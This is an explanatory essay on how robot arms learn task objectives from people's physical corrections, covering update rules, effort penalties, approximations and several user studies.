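# Whether a Robot Should Rely on Human Physical Guidance When Learning Its Objective

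## Physical guidance, learned objectives and three ways to rely on a person

Physical human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies contact between people and robots. Contact may be part of the robot's job, as when it helps somebody stand up, or it may happen because the robot is doing the job badly and a person steps in. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case in which a robot arm carries someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm holds the mug high in the air, and the owner, who can see that the mug would break if it slipped, pushes the arm down by hand.

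The push moves the arm, which lowers the mug. It also takes the person some effort and provides evidence that they want the mug to travel close to the table. These three effects usually occur together, but not always. Somebody who stumbles against the arm moves it without wanting anything from it. Calling out "lower" conveys the wish with hardly any effort, but the arm stays where it is until its software acts on the word. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether the robot's plans should allow for motion that people supply, whether its objective should penalize their effort, and what the robot should learn about the task from a push.

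Let x be the arm's position and velocity, u_r the torque its motors apply at the joints, and u_h the torque from the person's hand. The arm then moves according to ẋ = f(x, u_r + u_h), where f stands for its dynamics. The torques are added because a joint responds the same way to a given torque whether it comes from a hand or a motor. This makes it tempting to plan on the person's help, since a planner that could predict u_h could leave that share of the work out of u_r.

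### Yielding without learning

Robots yielded to pushes long before they learned from them. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Sources of human feedback*, list three traditional responses to a push. The robot can reject the force and stay on course. It can switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors support the arm's weight so the person can move it freely. Or it can use impedance control, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call the most prevalent approach in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

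Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes the result as a robot that is soft when someone pushes it and stiff when it needs to apply force. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues run on their arm, the motor torque is

u_r = B(q̇_r − q̇) + K(q_r − q)

where q is the arm's joint position, q_r is the position the plan calls for at that moment, and the dots mark velocities. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B the strength of the damper. A low K gives an arm that feels compliant.

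The formula implies that a person who wants to hold the arm away from its path must keep supplying a torque of roughly K times the displacement. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the mug back up. Bajcsy and colleagues plotted the forces that people applied to such an arm, and the plots show repeated pushes because the arm kept returning to its original, wrong trajectory. The controller is safe and pleasant to touch, but it treats the push as a disturbance and so discards the information in it.

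### Features, weights and a hidden preference

To use that information, a robot needs an objective that a push can change. The usual choice is a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going better, built as a weighted sum of measured aspects of the task. Such an aspect is a feature, written φ: the height of the mug above the table, the tilt of the cup, the distance from the person's body, the length of the path. The weights, written θ, express how much each feature matters. Losey and colleagues write the reward at each moment as

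r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) = θ · φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

The first term represents the task, and the second represents the person's effort, scaled by λ. Effort grows with the square of the input, so a push twice as hard counts four times as much. Losey and colleagues note that they could have treated effort as another feature with its own weight, but listed it separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance. Φ is the sum of the features along a whole trajectory, and the robot plans by looking for the trajectory that maximizes θ · Φ.

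An invented example shows what goes wrong with the mug. Suppose the arm scores paths on directness and on closeness to the table, each from 0 to 1. A straight path scores 1.0 and 0.2, and a path that dips early scores 0.8 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on directness and 0 on closeness, the straight path has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.8. If the weight on closeness rises to 0.5, the dipping path has the higher total, 1.25 to 1.1. The planner correctly finds the best path for its weights in both cases, but in the first case those weights differ from the owner's.

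Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward weights that would make it sensible, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. Researchers first applied it to complete demonstrations, which the robot studied afterwards. A push is a much smaller sample of behaviour, but the same reasoning applies. If the owner pushes down, weights under which "down" is a good move become more likely, and weights under which it is pointless become less likely. People push imprecisely, so the inference assumes only that better pushes are more probable than worse ones. Unlike a simple shift in the robot's path, the learned weights also affect how it moves in later situations. As Losey and colleagues point out, a robot that has learned from a correction near one table will also keep closer to a second table further on.

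A single correction may be no better than what the robot was already doing. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and take over its controls when it was failing or stalling. By the study's reference measure of action quality, the human's action beat the robot's in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. These people steered remotely, so the figures may not apply to physical guidance, but they are a reason not to treat a correction as perfect behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected path is better than what the robot was about to do. Using 876 corrections from 120 users, Wang also finds evidence in the timing of corrections. The path people chose was the better guide to the goal they had in mind, while the robot's behaviour leading up to a correction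 was a good predictor of when they would correct it.

The last part of the formal model is the robot's decision problem, which is a partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent picks actions one after another, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. In a partially observable one, part of the state is hidden, so the agent acts on its beliefs about that part and updates them as observations come in. For the mug-carrying arm, the hidden part is θ. If θ were known from the start, the owner would never need to touch the arm. The joint positions are known, but how much the owner cares about height is not, so the arm keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and treats each push as an observation that updates it.

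Losey and colleagues point out that, unusually, the robot in this set-up learns about θ from the same event that changes its state. The observation is a force, which moves the arm and enters the reward as a cost, whereas in a textbook problem of this kind, reading a sensor does not change the world.

### Three senses of "rely"

Whether a robot should rely on physical guidance is unclear until we define "rely," which could mean at least three things.

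One way to rely on the person is to learn from the push. The arm lowers its estimate of how high the mug should travel and finishes the task accordingly. The robot relies on the person as a student relies on a teacher, and becomes better able to work alone. How to do this well is debatable because corrections are noisy, but few people who work on the problem think a robot should ignore the information.

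Another is to plan on the assumption that a push will come. If the arm predicts that the owner will press down as the mug nears the table, it can save torque by leaving the descent to the owner. The mug lands gently if the owner pushes, but stays in the air if the owner has gone to answer the door. This risk comes from the plan, so it exists even if the robot's weights are perfectly correct.

The remaining sense of reliance, dependence on intervention, is harder to notice because the robot need not predict anything about people. It may learn features, values or policies that hold only while someone keeps intervening. (A policy maps what the robot observes to what it does, and a value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state.) This dependence can arise without anyone intending it. For example, an arm might train for weeks beside an attentive person who rights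 every tilted mug before it spills. In the arm's records, tilted mugs nearly always arrive full, so a value function fitted to those records will rate tilting as harmless. That rating is accurate as long as the person is there.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *RaC* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human recoveries and corrections, compares ending a simulated training episode as soon as the human intervention is over with letting the robot's policy resume control. Stopping early made better use of additional data. *RaC* suggests that this is because both the human and the policy shape what follows an intervention, so the robot trains on situations it would not reach by itself. This is a hypothesis about one simulated task, and the experiment does not isolate the effect, but it describes the mechanism well.

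The dispute, then, is about whether a robot should plan on help and whether it should depend on intervention. Bajcsy and colleagues propose that, when planning, "the robot should not rely on the human to move the robot" and should consider a push only for its information value. The opposing view is that a good partner anticipates help. Losey and colleagues grant that an exact solution to their own decision problem would support this view, because human inputs change both the state and the reward, and a robot that could predict those inputs should choose its actions accordingly.

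### Taking the person away

Both disputed kinds of reliance have a consequence that researchers can measure by testing the robot alone. The robot's success in that test is its autonomous performance, and the difference between this and its success with the person present shows how much the person contributed.

Several recent studies of robots trained under human supervision use a version of this test. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robot hand while an operator stands by with a foot pedal that transfers control. They disable the pedal for the final measurement, so the operator can hit the emergency stop but cannot otherwise intervene. Time-outs, drops and departures from the workspace all count as failures. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give every method 20 attempts at each task from the same set of starting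 positions, and no human takes over.

The result shows what a robot loses by relying on a person who then lets go, but reliance may still be the right choice in a task where the person will certainly be there, such as one that takes two to perform.

Success with a person present cannot replace a test without them. The arm responds to u_r + u_h, so a mug can arrive safely however the robot and the person divide the work. The same problem appears in *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026), where each successful human correction during training completes the task, so the success rate looks good whether or not the robot has learned anything. One of the methods compared in the paper still needed frequent intervention after an hour of training. In the final evaluation it completed the tasks in 13.7% of trials on average, against 98.3% for the paper's own method. This looks more like slow learning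 than learning that the operator had spoiled, but a success rate measured during training would have hidden either problem.

A common substitute is to count how often people step in. *ARMADA* (2025) measures reliance on people by the human intervention rate over three evaluation rounds, and reports a fall of 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a rival system. The count is useful for working out how many robots one person can supervise, but it depends on the supervisor's habits and the training procedure as well as the robot's skill. For example, *ARMADA* needed more interventions than its rival in the first round because of the way it rewinds after a failure. Gu and colleagues, whose intervention ratio also fell, say that it measures the burden of supervision, not autonomous performance.

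Data from Yin and colleagues show that an operator can stop intervening before the robot can do the task reliably alone. On a pick-and-place task, the operator's share of control under their comparison method fell to zero, averaged over five episodes. With the pedal disabled, so that the operator could not take over, the same method succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. The small sample of five episodes may explain part of the gap, and the operator's instructions may explain more. The operator was to take over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave the workspace, so a robot that simply ran out of time would fail without any intervention.

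When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the robot's motion can also fail to show what it has learned. Losey and colleagues had twelve people correct an arm under two learning rules, one that adjusts every weight after a push and one that adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most. They then computed regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the ideal trajectory, both for the path the arm took with the person's hand on it and for the path it would plan from its final weights. When two features needed correcting, the rule that adjusts one weight at a time ended with weights closer to the true ones and lower regret on the planned path. On the path taken, the choice of rule had no significant main effect. An observer who scored only the executed motion could have rated the two robots about equally good, and would have learned little about which would perform better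 without a person correcting it.

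## The mug-carrying arm that treats a push only as information

Bajcsy and colleagues give the mug-carrying arm a reward that penalizes every push through the term λ‖u_h‖². In a blog post about the work, they explain that they want the robot to learn from people without burdening them with constant intervention. Losey and colleagues give the other reason in a footnote, which says that the robot "should not rely on human guidance."

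The arm does not rely on its owner because its algorithm uses an approximation that makes the problem solvable and a set of features that leaves people out. The penalty in the problem statement plays no part in this, because it drops out before the robot plans or learns.

### The exact problem favours anticipation

A planner that is penalized for pushes will still rely on them if it expects a push to gain more reward than the penalty removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, so a push of strength 2 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The arm does not know whether the owner likes the mug carried high or low. If it can predict that the owner will push it the right way with that strength, and the resulting motion is worth 1 in task reward, then waiting halfway up for the push nets 0.6. The arm could supply the same torque itself without a penalty, but it does not know which way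 to move. A larger λ makes such plans less attractive but does not rule them out.

An exact solution would therefore account for future pushes, as Losey and colleagues acknowledge. It might even provoke them, because information has value in a partially observable problem. For example, an arm that is unsure how high to carry the mug could dip slightly to see whether the owner objects.

Nobody can compute that solution fast enough to use it. The state of a seven-joint arm includes seven positions, seven velocities, and a hidden weight for each feature. Losey and colleagues cite a solver that could not find an exact answer within one second on a toy problem with a four-dimensional state, and a robot being guided by hand needs an answer in milliseconds to seconds.

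They turn instead to the QMDP approximation, in which the robot plans as though it will learn θ exactly at the next timestep. For each possible θ, the robot works out how good an action would be if that θ were true, and then it averages the results according to its current belief b:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

Suppose the arm assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the mug low and 0.3 to the owner wanting it high. Lowering the mug is worth 10 if the owner wants it low and 2 if the owner wants it high, while keeping it up is worth 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. The expected value is 7.6 for lowering the mug and 5.2 for keeping it up, so the arm lowers it.

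This calculation includes no future pushes. Each of the four values assumes that the arm knows the weights from the next step onwards, so it would need no correction. Losey and colleagues note that, because of this approximation, their robot "never relies on the human for guidance" and plans as if it were doing the task alone.

They also regard this as good design, though they put it more mildly than in the footnote. They write that "we do not necessarily want to account for" human actions when planning. "Not necessarily" leaves room for tasks that need both the person and the robot, but an arm with the right weights can carry the mug alone.

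However, this approximation means the arm never makes the exploratory dip. It plans as if it will know everything at the next step, so it has no reason to gather information now. Bajcsy and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that a robot with more features will have to work out which one a person is correcting. They say this will probably require active information gathering, which their own planner cannot do.

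### From a force to an intended path

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of the person who gives it. Both papers assume that people push noisily but sensibly:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

Here Q is the value of the combined torque if the robot behaves optimally from then on. A push whose value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, so people make mistakes, but large mistakes are rare. The older view of pushes as disturbances corresponds to a formula in which the probability of each push does not depend on θ, so the robot can learn nothing about θ from being pushed.

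The model does not account for accidental pushes. If someone stumbles against an arm under impedance control, the arm springs back as soon as they move away. The learning arm treats the same stumble as evidence about its objective and may carry the mug differently for the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues argue from the premise that interventions are often intentional, and they told their participants to correct the robot. Their experiments therefore cannot show how often an arm in a busy kitchen would learn from an accidental bump.

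Computing Q for every candidate θ means solving a planning problem for each, which is again too slow. The way round this is to convert the force into a path. The robot takes its planned path ξ_r and bends it in the direction of the push to get the intended trajectory ξ_h:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h holds the person's force at the moment of the push and zero at all other moments, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends like an elastic string pinned at both ends. The pushed point moves most, nearby points move less, and the start and goal stay fixed. With ordinary Euclidean distance in place of A, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike in the path.

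The model of the person now applies to whole paths:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

People tend to push towards paths that score well by their own weights and are not too far from the robot's plan. In this formula, λ is an assumption about how reluctant people are to push hard, whereas earlier it was a penalty on the robot.

### One push worked through

The robot then looks for the most probable θ given the pushes so far, starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on its initial weights. After some simplification, Bajcsy and colleagues arrive at a short rule:

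new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The rule compares the feature totals of the intended and planned paths and moves each weight in the direction of the difference. The constant α is the spread of the prior and in practice serves as a learning rate.

Suppose the planned path has a height total of 6 and the owner's downward push produces an intended path with a total of 4. With α = 0.1, the weight on height changes by 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.2. If the weight started at 0, height had no effect on a path's score before the push, and each unit of height now lowers the score by 0.2.

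Next, the arm replans. Suppose path length has a fixed weight of −1, and the arm can take a straight path, with length 3 and height total 6, or a low path, with length 3.5 and height total 2. Before the push, the straight path scores −3 and the low path −3.5, so the arm goes straight. After the push, the scores are −4.2 and −3.9, so the arm takes the low path. The push lowered the height total by 2, while replanning lowered it by 4, from 6 to 2. The cycle of planning, pushing, updating and replanning repeats at every timestep until the task ends.

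If nobody pushes, U_h is zero, the intended path equals the planned one and the weights stay the same, so the robot does not treat being left alone as approval. A harder push bends the path further and changes the weights more. The person's effort therefore sets the size of the update, although effort enters the formal problem as a penalty.

The arm always replans the whole path from start to goal, even halfway through the task. If each new plan began wherever the owner was holding the arm, the spring would have nothing to pull against, and the arm would go limp. Losey and colleagues want the owner to feel some resistance so that the owner can tell where the arm is heading and whether it needs another push.

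The rule matches an existing one from coactive learning, where a person improves a robot's proposed path by moving a waypoint, and closely resembles one from maximum margin planning, which learns from full demonstrations. Bajcsy and colleagues contributed the derivation, which starts from a hidden objective and a force on a moving arm.

### Where the effort penalty goes

The update rule contains no λ. The explanation in both papers is that the penalty ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² does not depend on θ, so it cannot favor one θ over another. This is true of the penalty term itself, but to turn the formula for paths into a proper probability, the robot must divide by a total over every path the person might have intended, and that total depends on both θ and λ. Both papers replace the total with an approximation around the planned path that keeps only that path's reward, so λ no longer affects the weights.

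The planner does not use λ either. It maximizes θ · Φ(ξ), and the features describe only the state of the arm, such as the height and tilt of the mug. If λ changed from 0.1 to 100, the arm would plan the same paths and learn the same weights from the same pushes.

The choice of features does as much as the QMDP approximation to keep the owner's future actions out of the robot's plan. The general form of the reward allows features that depend on the owner's action, u_h. If a designer had included one, the planner would have had to predict what the owner would do along a path before scoring it. The features here depend only on the state, so the planner doesn't need that prediction.

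The footnote is therefore a poor guide to building such an arm. Raising λ will not make this robot more self-reliant, and setting λ to zero will not make it rely on people, although these changes could have those effects in a robot that learned λ or used it in planning. In a later paper, *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combine physical corrections with spoken ones. Their model of a correction includes the same effort term, which they explain as people's reluctance to make large changes, but λ is again missing from the rule that updates the weights.

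### What the simulations can and cannot show

Losey and colleagues used simulations to check how much their shortcuts hurt performance. In one, a simulated person guides a point robot carrying a cup across a flat world. The person wants the cup near the table, but the robot initially gives this preference a probability of only 0.1. When the person pushed as the model predicts, a slow, offline QMDP solution had a final normalized regret of 0.55, and the real-time algorithm had 0.62. Losey and colleagues consider this gap negligible compared with the much larger gap between either method and impedance control.

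They call the offline solution a gold standard, but it is also a QMDP solution, so it too ignores future pushes when planning. The comparison shows that, in a small problem, the arm performs almost as well when it estimates a single θ and plans paths instead of policies. It cannot show how much performance the arm loses by not anticipating its owner's pushes, and neither paper reports an experiment that could.

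Another simulation compared a robot that learns from pushes with one that only changes its path. After each push, the second robot adopted the intended trajectory as its new plan but never updated its weights. Both robots were carrying coffee over a laptop, against the person's wishes. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop and followed the preferred path unaided. The other robot needed more corrections because each one changed its path only locally. According to one sentence in the journal article, the simulated person expended more effort with the learning robot. That sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because the caption of the figure it describes and the conclusion of the same passage both give the opposite result.

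### Ten people and a cup

The first user study compared the learning arm with an arm that had the same impedance controller but fixed weights. Ten people each worked with both versions of a seven-joint Kinova JACO2. After a practice task, they did three tasks in which they corrected the arm for tilting a cup, carrying it too high, or carrying it over a laptop. They tried each task twice with each version, for 120 runs in total.

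People applied less force to the learning arm than to the other arm (F(1,116) = 86.29), touched it for less time (F(1,116) = 75.52) and achieved a lower task cost with it (F(1,116) = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point survey scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of their wishes at 5.10 on average, against 1.70 for the other arm, and its collaboration at 4.80, against 1.80.

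Participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable than the impedance arm. One described pushing until the learning arm seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. Practice did not help with the learning arm, but second attempts with the impedance arm were marginally better. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that the impedance arm may be easier to get used to, which seems reasonable because it acts like a spring and responds the same way every time.

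For each run, the researchers computed cost as the difference between the executed path's value and the ideal path's value for the one feature that needed correcting. The executed path includes the help of the person's hand, but the force and time measures partly make up for that. The learning arm came closer to the ideal path while people touched it less, so its motors must have been producing more of the correct motion without help. This is good indirect evidence that the arm performed better autonomously. The study did not include a run with the learned weights and no hand on the arm, which would have been direct evidence.

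The study also provides no evidence on whether a robot should plan on help, because neither version of the arm did. The two versions differ only in whether a push changes θ, so the results support learning from pushes.

The study had only ten participants, all members of the Berkeley university community with technical backgrounds. Each task had just two features, path length and the one that was wrong, and the researchers picked both. They also chose the objective, because they needed a known one to compute a cost, and showed participants the robot's original path and the path to aim for. An owner at home would have to notice what is wrong and decide what would be better before pushing, without being shown either.

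### Corrections nobody meant to make

In the first study, only one feature was wrong, so every push taught the arm about that feature. In practice, somebody who presses down on a seven-joint arm to lower a mug will often tilt it as well. If the push lowers the height total by 2 and raises the tilt total by 0.5, the update rule with α = 0.1 subtracts 0.2 from the weight on height, as the owner wanted, but also adds 0.05 to the weight on tilt. The arm now slightly favours tilting, so the owner has to correct that later and might disturb something else in the process.

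In a 2018 conference paper, Bajcsy, Losey and the same co-authors proposed a remedy, the rule that adjusts one weight at a time on the assumption that each push is about the feature it changes most. The paper's abstract appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In the example, the rule would lower the weight on height and leave the weight on tilt unchanged. A person can still correct several features during a task, one push after another.

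The rule approximates a slower calculation. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would change its best path, and then find the weight that best explains the push. That takes too long on a moving arm, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. This shortcut goes wrong when a push accidentally changes one feature more than it changes the feature the person meant to correct, because the robot then learns only from the accidental change.

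Losey and colleagues first tested the remedy on simulated people. A person who always pushed perfectly got the same result whether the robot updated every weight or only one. They then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body while correcting it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one. The extra corrections undid what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person.

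The second user study compared the two rules on the JACO2 with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. This time the arm's objective had three features: path length, distance from the table and the orientation of the cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

The one-weight rule's advantage in final weights held only when both the height and the cup's orientation were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the one-weight rule better protected the orientation but left the arm further from the correct height than the rule that updated everything (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues call this surprising. One possible cause is that whenever a downward push happened to change the tilt most, the one-weight rule discarded the information about height, which was the only thing the person needed to teach.

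Under the one-weight rule, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both the cup task (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table task (F(1,81) = 22.02). Participants agreed that they had less to undo, but they rated their overall success about the same and used no less force or time. They also knew which rule was in use, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect what the researchers had told them. According to the abstract that CHAI reprints, people teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features," though "mainly" would probably be more accurate than "especially", given the journal article's fuller account.

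This study has the better measures of what happens once the person lets go. The planned path includes no human force, but it is only calculated, so it contains none of the errors a real arm makes in following its plan. It also uses the same cup, start and goal as in training. Bajcsy and colleagues say that how and when to apply a learned objective to new tasks is still an open question.

The update rule also assumes that, given θ, each push is independent of the others, which is false when one push undoes the effect of an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) drops this assumption. Its robot interprets the corrections as a sequence in which the person trades immediate improvement against better performance over the whole task. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objectives better to this robot than to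 one that treated each correction separately or one that waited for the final path.

*QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader and colleagues, addresses the ambiguity by letting people talk as well as push. A driver who nudges the steering wheel near traffic cones might care about the cones, the lane or a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model identifies the features that the sentence concerns, and the update barely changes the other weights. *QuickLAP* thus uses the driver's words to interpret a push, whereas the one-weight rule relies on the size of each change. Across a simulated driving task and a manipulation task, it cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with methods that used physical corrections alone or combined the two kinds of feedback by simple heuristics. The physical-only method is essentially the 2017 update rule, so the result gives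 some idea of how much ambiguity remains when the robot has only a push to learn from.

### When people do not push

All these methods try to interpret the pushes a robot receives. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether people push when they should. Sixty participants each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script.

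People supervising the bad robot tended to withhold corrections that it needed (p < 0.0001), and those supervising the good robot were more prone to give corrections that it did not need (p = 0.0171). The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would trust a good robot too much and miss its errors, and would interrupt a bad robot needlessly. The study supported one assumption behind the model, that people trade effort against precision, since corrections that took more physical effort were more precise. This link was weaker for a bad robot that exaggerated its movements to make its goal obvious than for one that took the shortest route.

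The task in that study was to choose the right hole, so its findings may not apply to learning weights on features. But if people treat a mug-carrying arm the same way, an arm with good weights would receive some unnecessary pushes, and each would move its weights a little, possibly away from the right values. An arm with bad weights would receive too few pushes and go on carrying the mug too high, because the update rule changes the weights only when someone pushes.

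## The penalty on human effort: fixed cost, planning term or learned feature

The mug-carrying arm's planner and update rule don't use λ, but a designer could still use the penalty. A planner that predicts pushes could subtract the penalty when scoring plans, a learning rule could treat effort as another feature and estimate its weight, or the designer could fix λ in advance to describe how reluctant people are to push. The worked examples in this section are deduced from the published formulas using invented numbers, and none is a published result.

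### What the penalty does in a plan

Suppose the arm can lower the mug by itself, a little clumsily, for a task reward of 0.7. It can also hold still and leave the job to its owner, who helps with probability 0.9. The owner lowers the mug perfectly, for a reward of 1, but has to push with a strength of 1, which carries a penalty of λ. If no help comes, the mug stays up and the reward is zero. The expected reward for holding still is therefore 0.9(1 − λ), which equals 0.7 when λ is about 0.22. The arm waits for its owner if λ is below that value and lowers the mug itself if λ is above it.

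The threshold depends on the task. If the arm's own attempt is worth only 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.56. If the mug needs only half as strong a push, the squared effort falls to a quarter and the threshold rises to about 0.89. If a designer chose λ = 0.3 after watching people push hard, the arm would still wait whenever a light touch is enough.

Squaring the effort also penalizes a long, gentle push less than a short, firm one that delivers the same total push. A push of strength 1 for one second incurs a penalty of λ, while a push of strength 0.1 for ten seconds incurs 0.1λ. A planner that accounts for future help would therefore favor plans in which the owner keeps a hand on the arm for the whole journey, which a designer is unlikely to want.

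The penalty also applies only when help arrives. If the owner has gone to answer the door, nobody pushes, so the penalty is zero while the arm holds the mug in the air. Only the 0.9 probability of help accounts for this risk. With λ = 0.1, an arm that keeps using 0.9 values waiting at 0.81, but it earns nothing while the owner is away, when it could have earned 0.7 by acting alone.

A planner that assumes no help replaces the 0.9 with 0. Waiting is then worth nothing whatever λ is, so the arm acts. The penalty deters reliance only when it outweighs the benefit the robot expects from help, whereas assuming no help removes that benefit. If the owner really is dependable, though, the arm gives up an average of 0.11 per task when λ = 0.1.

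### Dividing the force between two players

Some controllers do plan on human effort. They use differential game theory, which models agents who act continuously on the same system, each trying to keep a cost low. Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, give the person and the robot a cost each. Both costs grow with the squared distance from a target and with the player's own squared effort, which has weight R_h for the person and R_r for the robot. In the cooperative version, the controller minimizes αJ_h + (1 − α)J_r, where J_h and J_r are the two costs and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person's cost counts. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

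The solution gives each player a force. Since both forces act on the arm in the same way, it follows from the published formulas that the person's planned share of the total is

(1 − α)R_r / ((1 − α)R_r + αR_h)

With equal effort weights, the controller plans for the person to supply a share 1 − α of the force, which is a tenth at α = 0.9 and four fifths at α = 0.2. No finite penalty brings this share to zero, because the penalty is squared and the first small amount of help adds almost nothing to it.

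Franceschi and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the arm at 1 m and a robot that wanted it at 0.5 m. When they lowered the weight on the robot's effort, the robot did more of the work and the person did less, but the arm settled at the same point. Under the cooperative controller, both players stopped pushing once the arm reached that point. Under a non-cooperative controller, and under one that treats the other player as a disturbance, they kept pushing against each other. Franceschi and colleagues suggest using the cooperative controller when the robot should assist and the non-cooperative one when it should lead.

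If the person lets go of the cooperative arm, the robot's half of the control law still pulls it towards the agreed point, though with less force than the plan assumed. The arm therefore fails less badly than the one that waits. But the robot still needs to know what the person wants. In preliminary tests on a UR5 arm, the researchers estimated the person's cost weights from behaviour but gave the robot the person's target.

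*DTRT* (2025) describes another controller for physical collaboration that uses a shared cost of the same form. In hazardous environments, the controller raises the coefficient on the person's cost so that the robot gives more priority to where the person wants to go. The same coefficient multiplies the person's effort cost, so by the formula above, raising it also reduces the share of the force that the person has to supply.

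### When the robot learns the weight

In the controllers just described, the designer sets the balance between the two players. Losey and colleagues describe an earlier game-theoretic controller by Li and colleagues (2016) in which the robot learns the relative weights of tracking error, human effort and robot effort from the interaction. The arm becomes less stiff when the person exerts more force. Once the person stops, it resumes the task as originally planned, so the learned weights affect how firmly it holds to its path but not the path itself.

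The mug-carrying arm's update rule would be a bad way to learn a weight on effort, because the robot would eventually treat human effort as desirable. Suppose a designer treats effort as another feature and gives it a starting weight of −1. The intended path contains the owner's effort and the planned path contains none, so each correction raises the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an effort of 2 in each correction, the weight rises by 0.2 every time, reaching zero after five corrections and becoming positive after six.

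The owner cannot lower the weight on effort again. A squared force is never negative, so every push raises the weight, and leaving the arm alone does not change it. The rule that adjusts one weight at a time does not prevent this and could make it worse. If a push changed effort more than it changed the mug's height, the arm would update only the weight on effort and learn nothing from the push about height.

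A planner that predicts pushes would act on the error. At a weight of +0.2, leaving the job to the owner is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, more than the 1 the arm would get for doing it perfectly itself. The arm would hold back from a task it could do, and might carry the mug badly to attract corrections. A planner that assumes no help expects zero human effort on every path, so the sign of the weight doesn't affect its choice.

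### Where the wrong sign comes from

The error arises because Losey and colleagues approximate the normaliser, the total over every path the person might have intended, in a way that leaves out the effect of λ.

The simplest case has a flat reward, meaning that every path scores the same. Let d be the deviation of the intended path from the planned one, and let it have n independent coordinates. The exact normaliser is then (π/λ)^(n/2), and the logarithm of the probability of one correction is

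(n/2) ln λ − (n/2) ln π − λ‖d‖²

The last term favours a small λ, because a reluctant person would rarely make a large correction. The first term favours a large λ, because a reluctant person makes small corrections often, and any small correction is therefore evidence of reluctance. The value of λ that best explains a set of corrections balances the two:

estimated λ = n / (2 × mean of ‖d‖²)

The estimate of λ is always positive. Harder pushes make it smaller, so the robot may conclude that people hardly mind pushing, but never that they enjoy it. A zero or negative λ is ruled out because the total over all possible paths would then be infinite.

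The approximate normaliser does not contain λ. If a robot learned λ, only the term −λ‖d‖² would therefore remain, and every correction would lower λ without limit. The following table compares the two calculations for deviations with two coordinates and a squared length of 2, using the same starting weight and learning rate as before. The weight on effort is −λ.

| Corrections so far | Weight on effort, approximate normaliser | Weight on effort, exact normaliser |
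|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.73 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| 6 | +0.20 | −0.58 |

The exact normaliser corrects the sign of the weight, which settles at −0.5, but the designer still has to decide what counts as an observation. If the owner pushes in one timestep out of ten and the robot includes the other nine as deviations of zero, the mean squared deviation falls to a tenth and the estimate of λ becomes ten times larger. When the reward is not flat, the robot must also estimate λ together with the other weights. A hard push may mean that the person doesn't mind pushing, that they care a great deal about the mug, or that the robot lacks a feature for whatever is wrong.

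### Fixing the cost in advance

A designer who fixes λ avoids these problems by assuming that everyone trades effort against improvement at the same rate, from the first push to the fiftieth, whatever the robot has done before. If so, two arms making the same visible mistake should receive much the same correction. If anything, people should step in sooner with the arm that fails more often, since an early push is more likely to be necessary.

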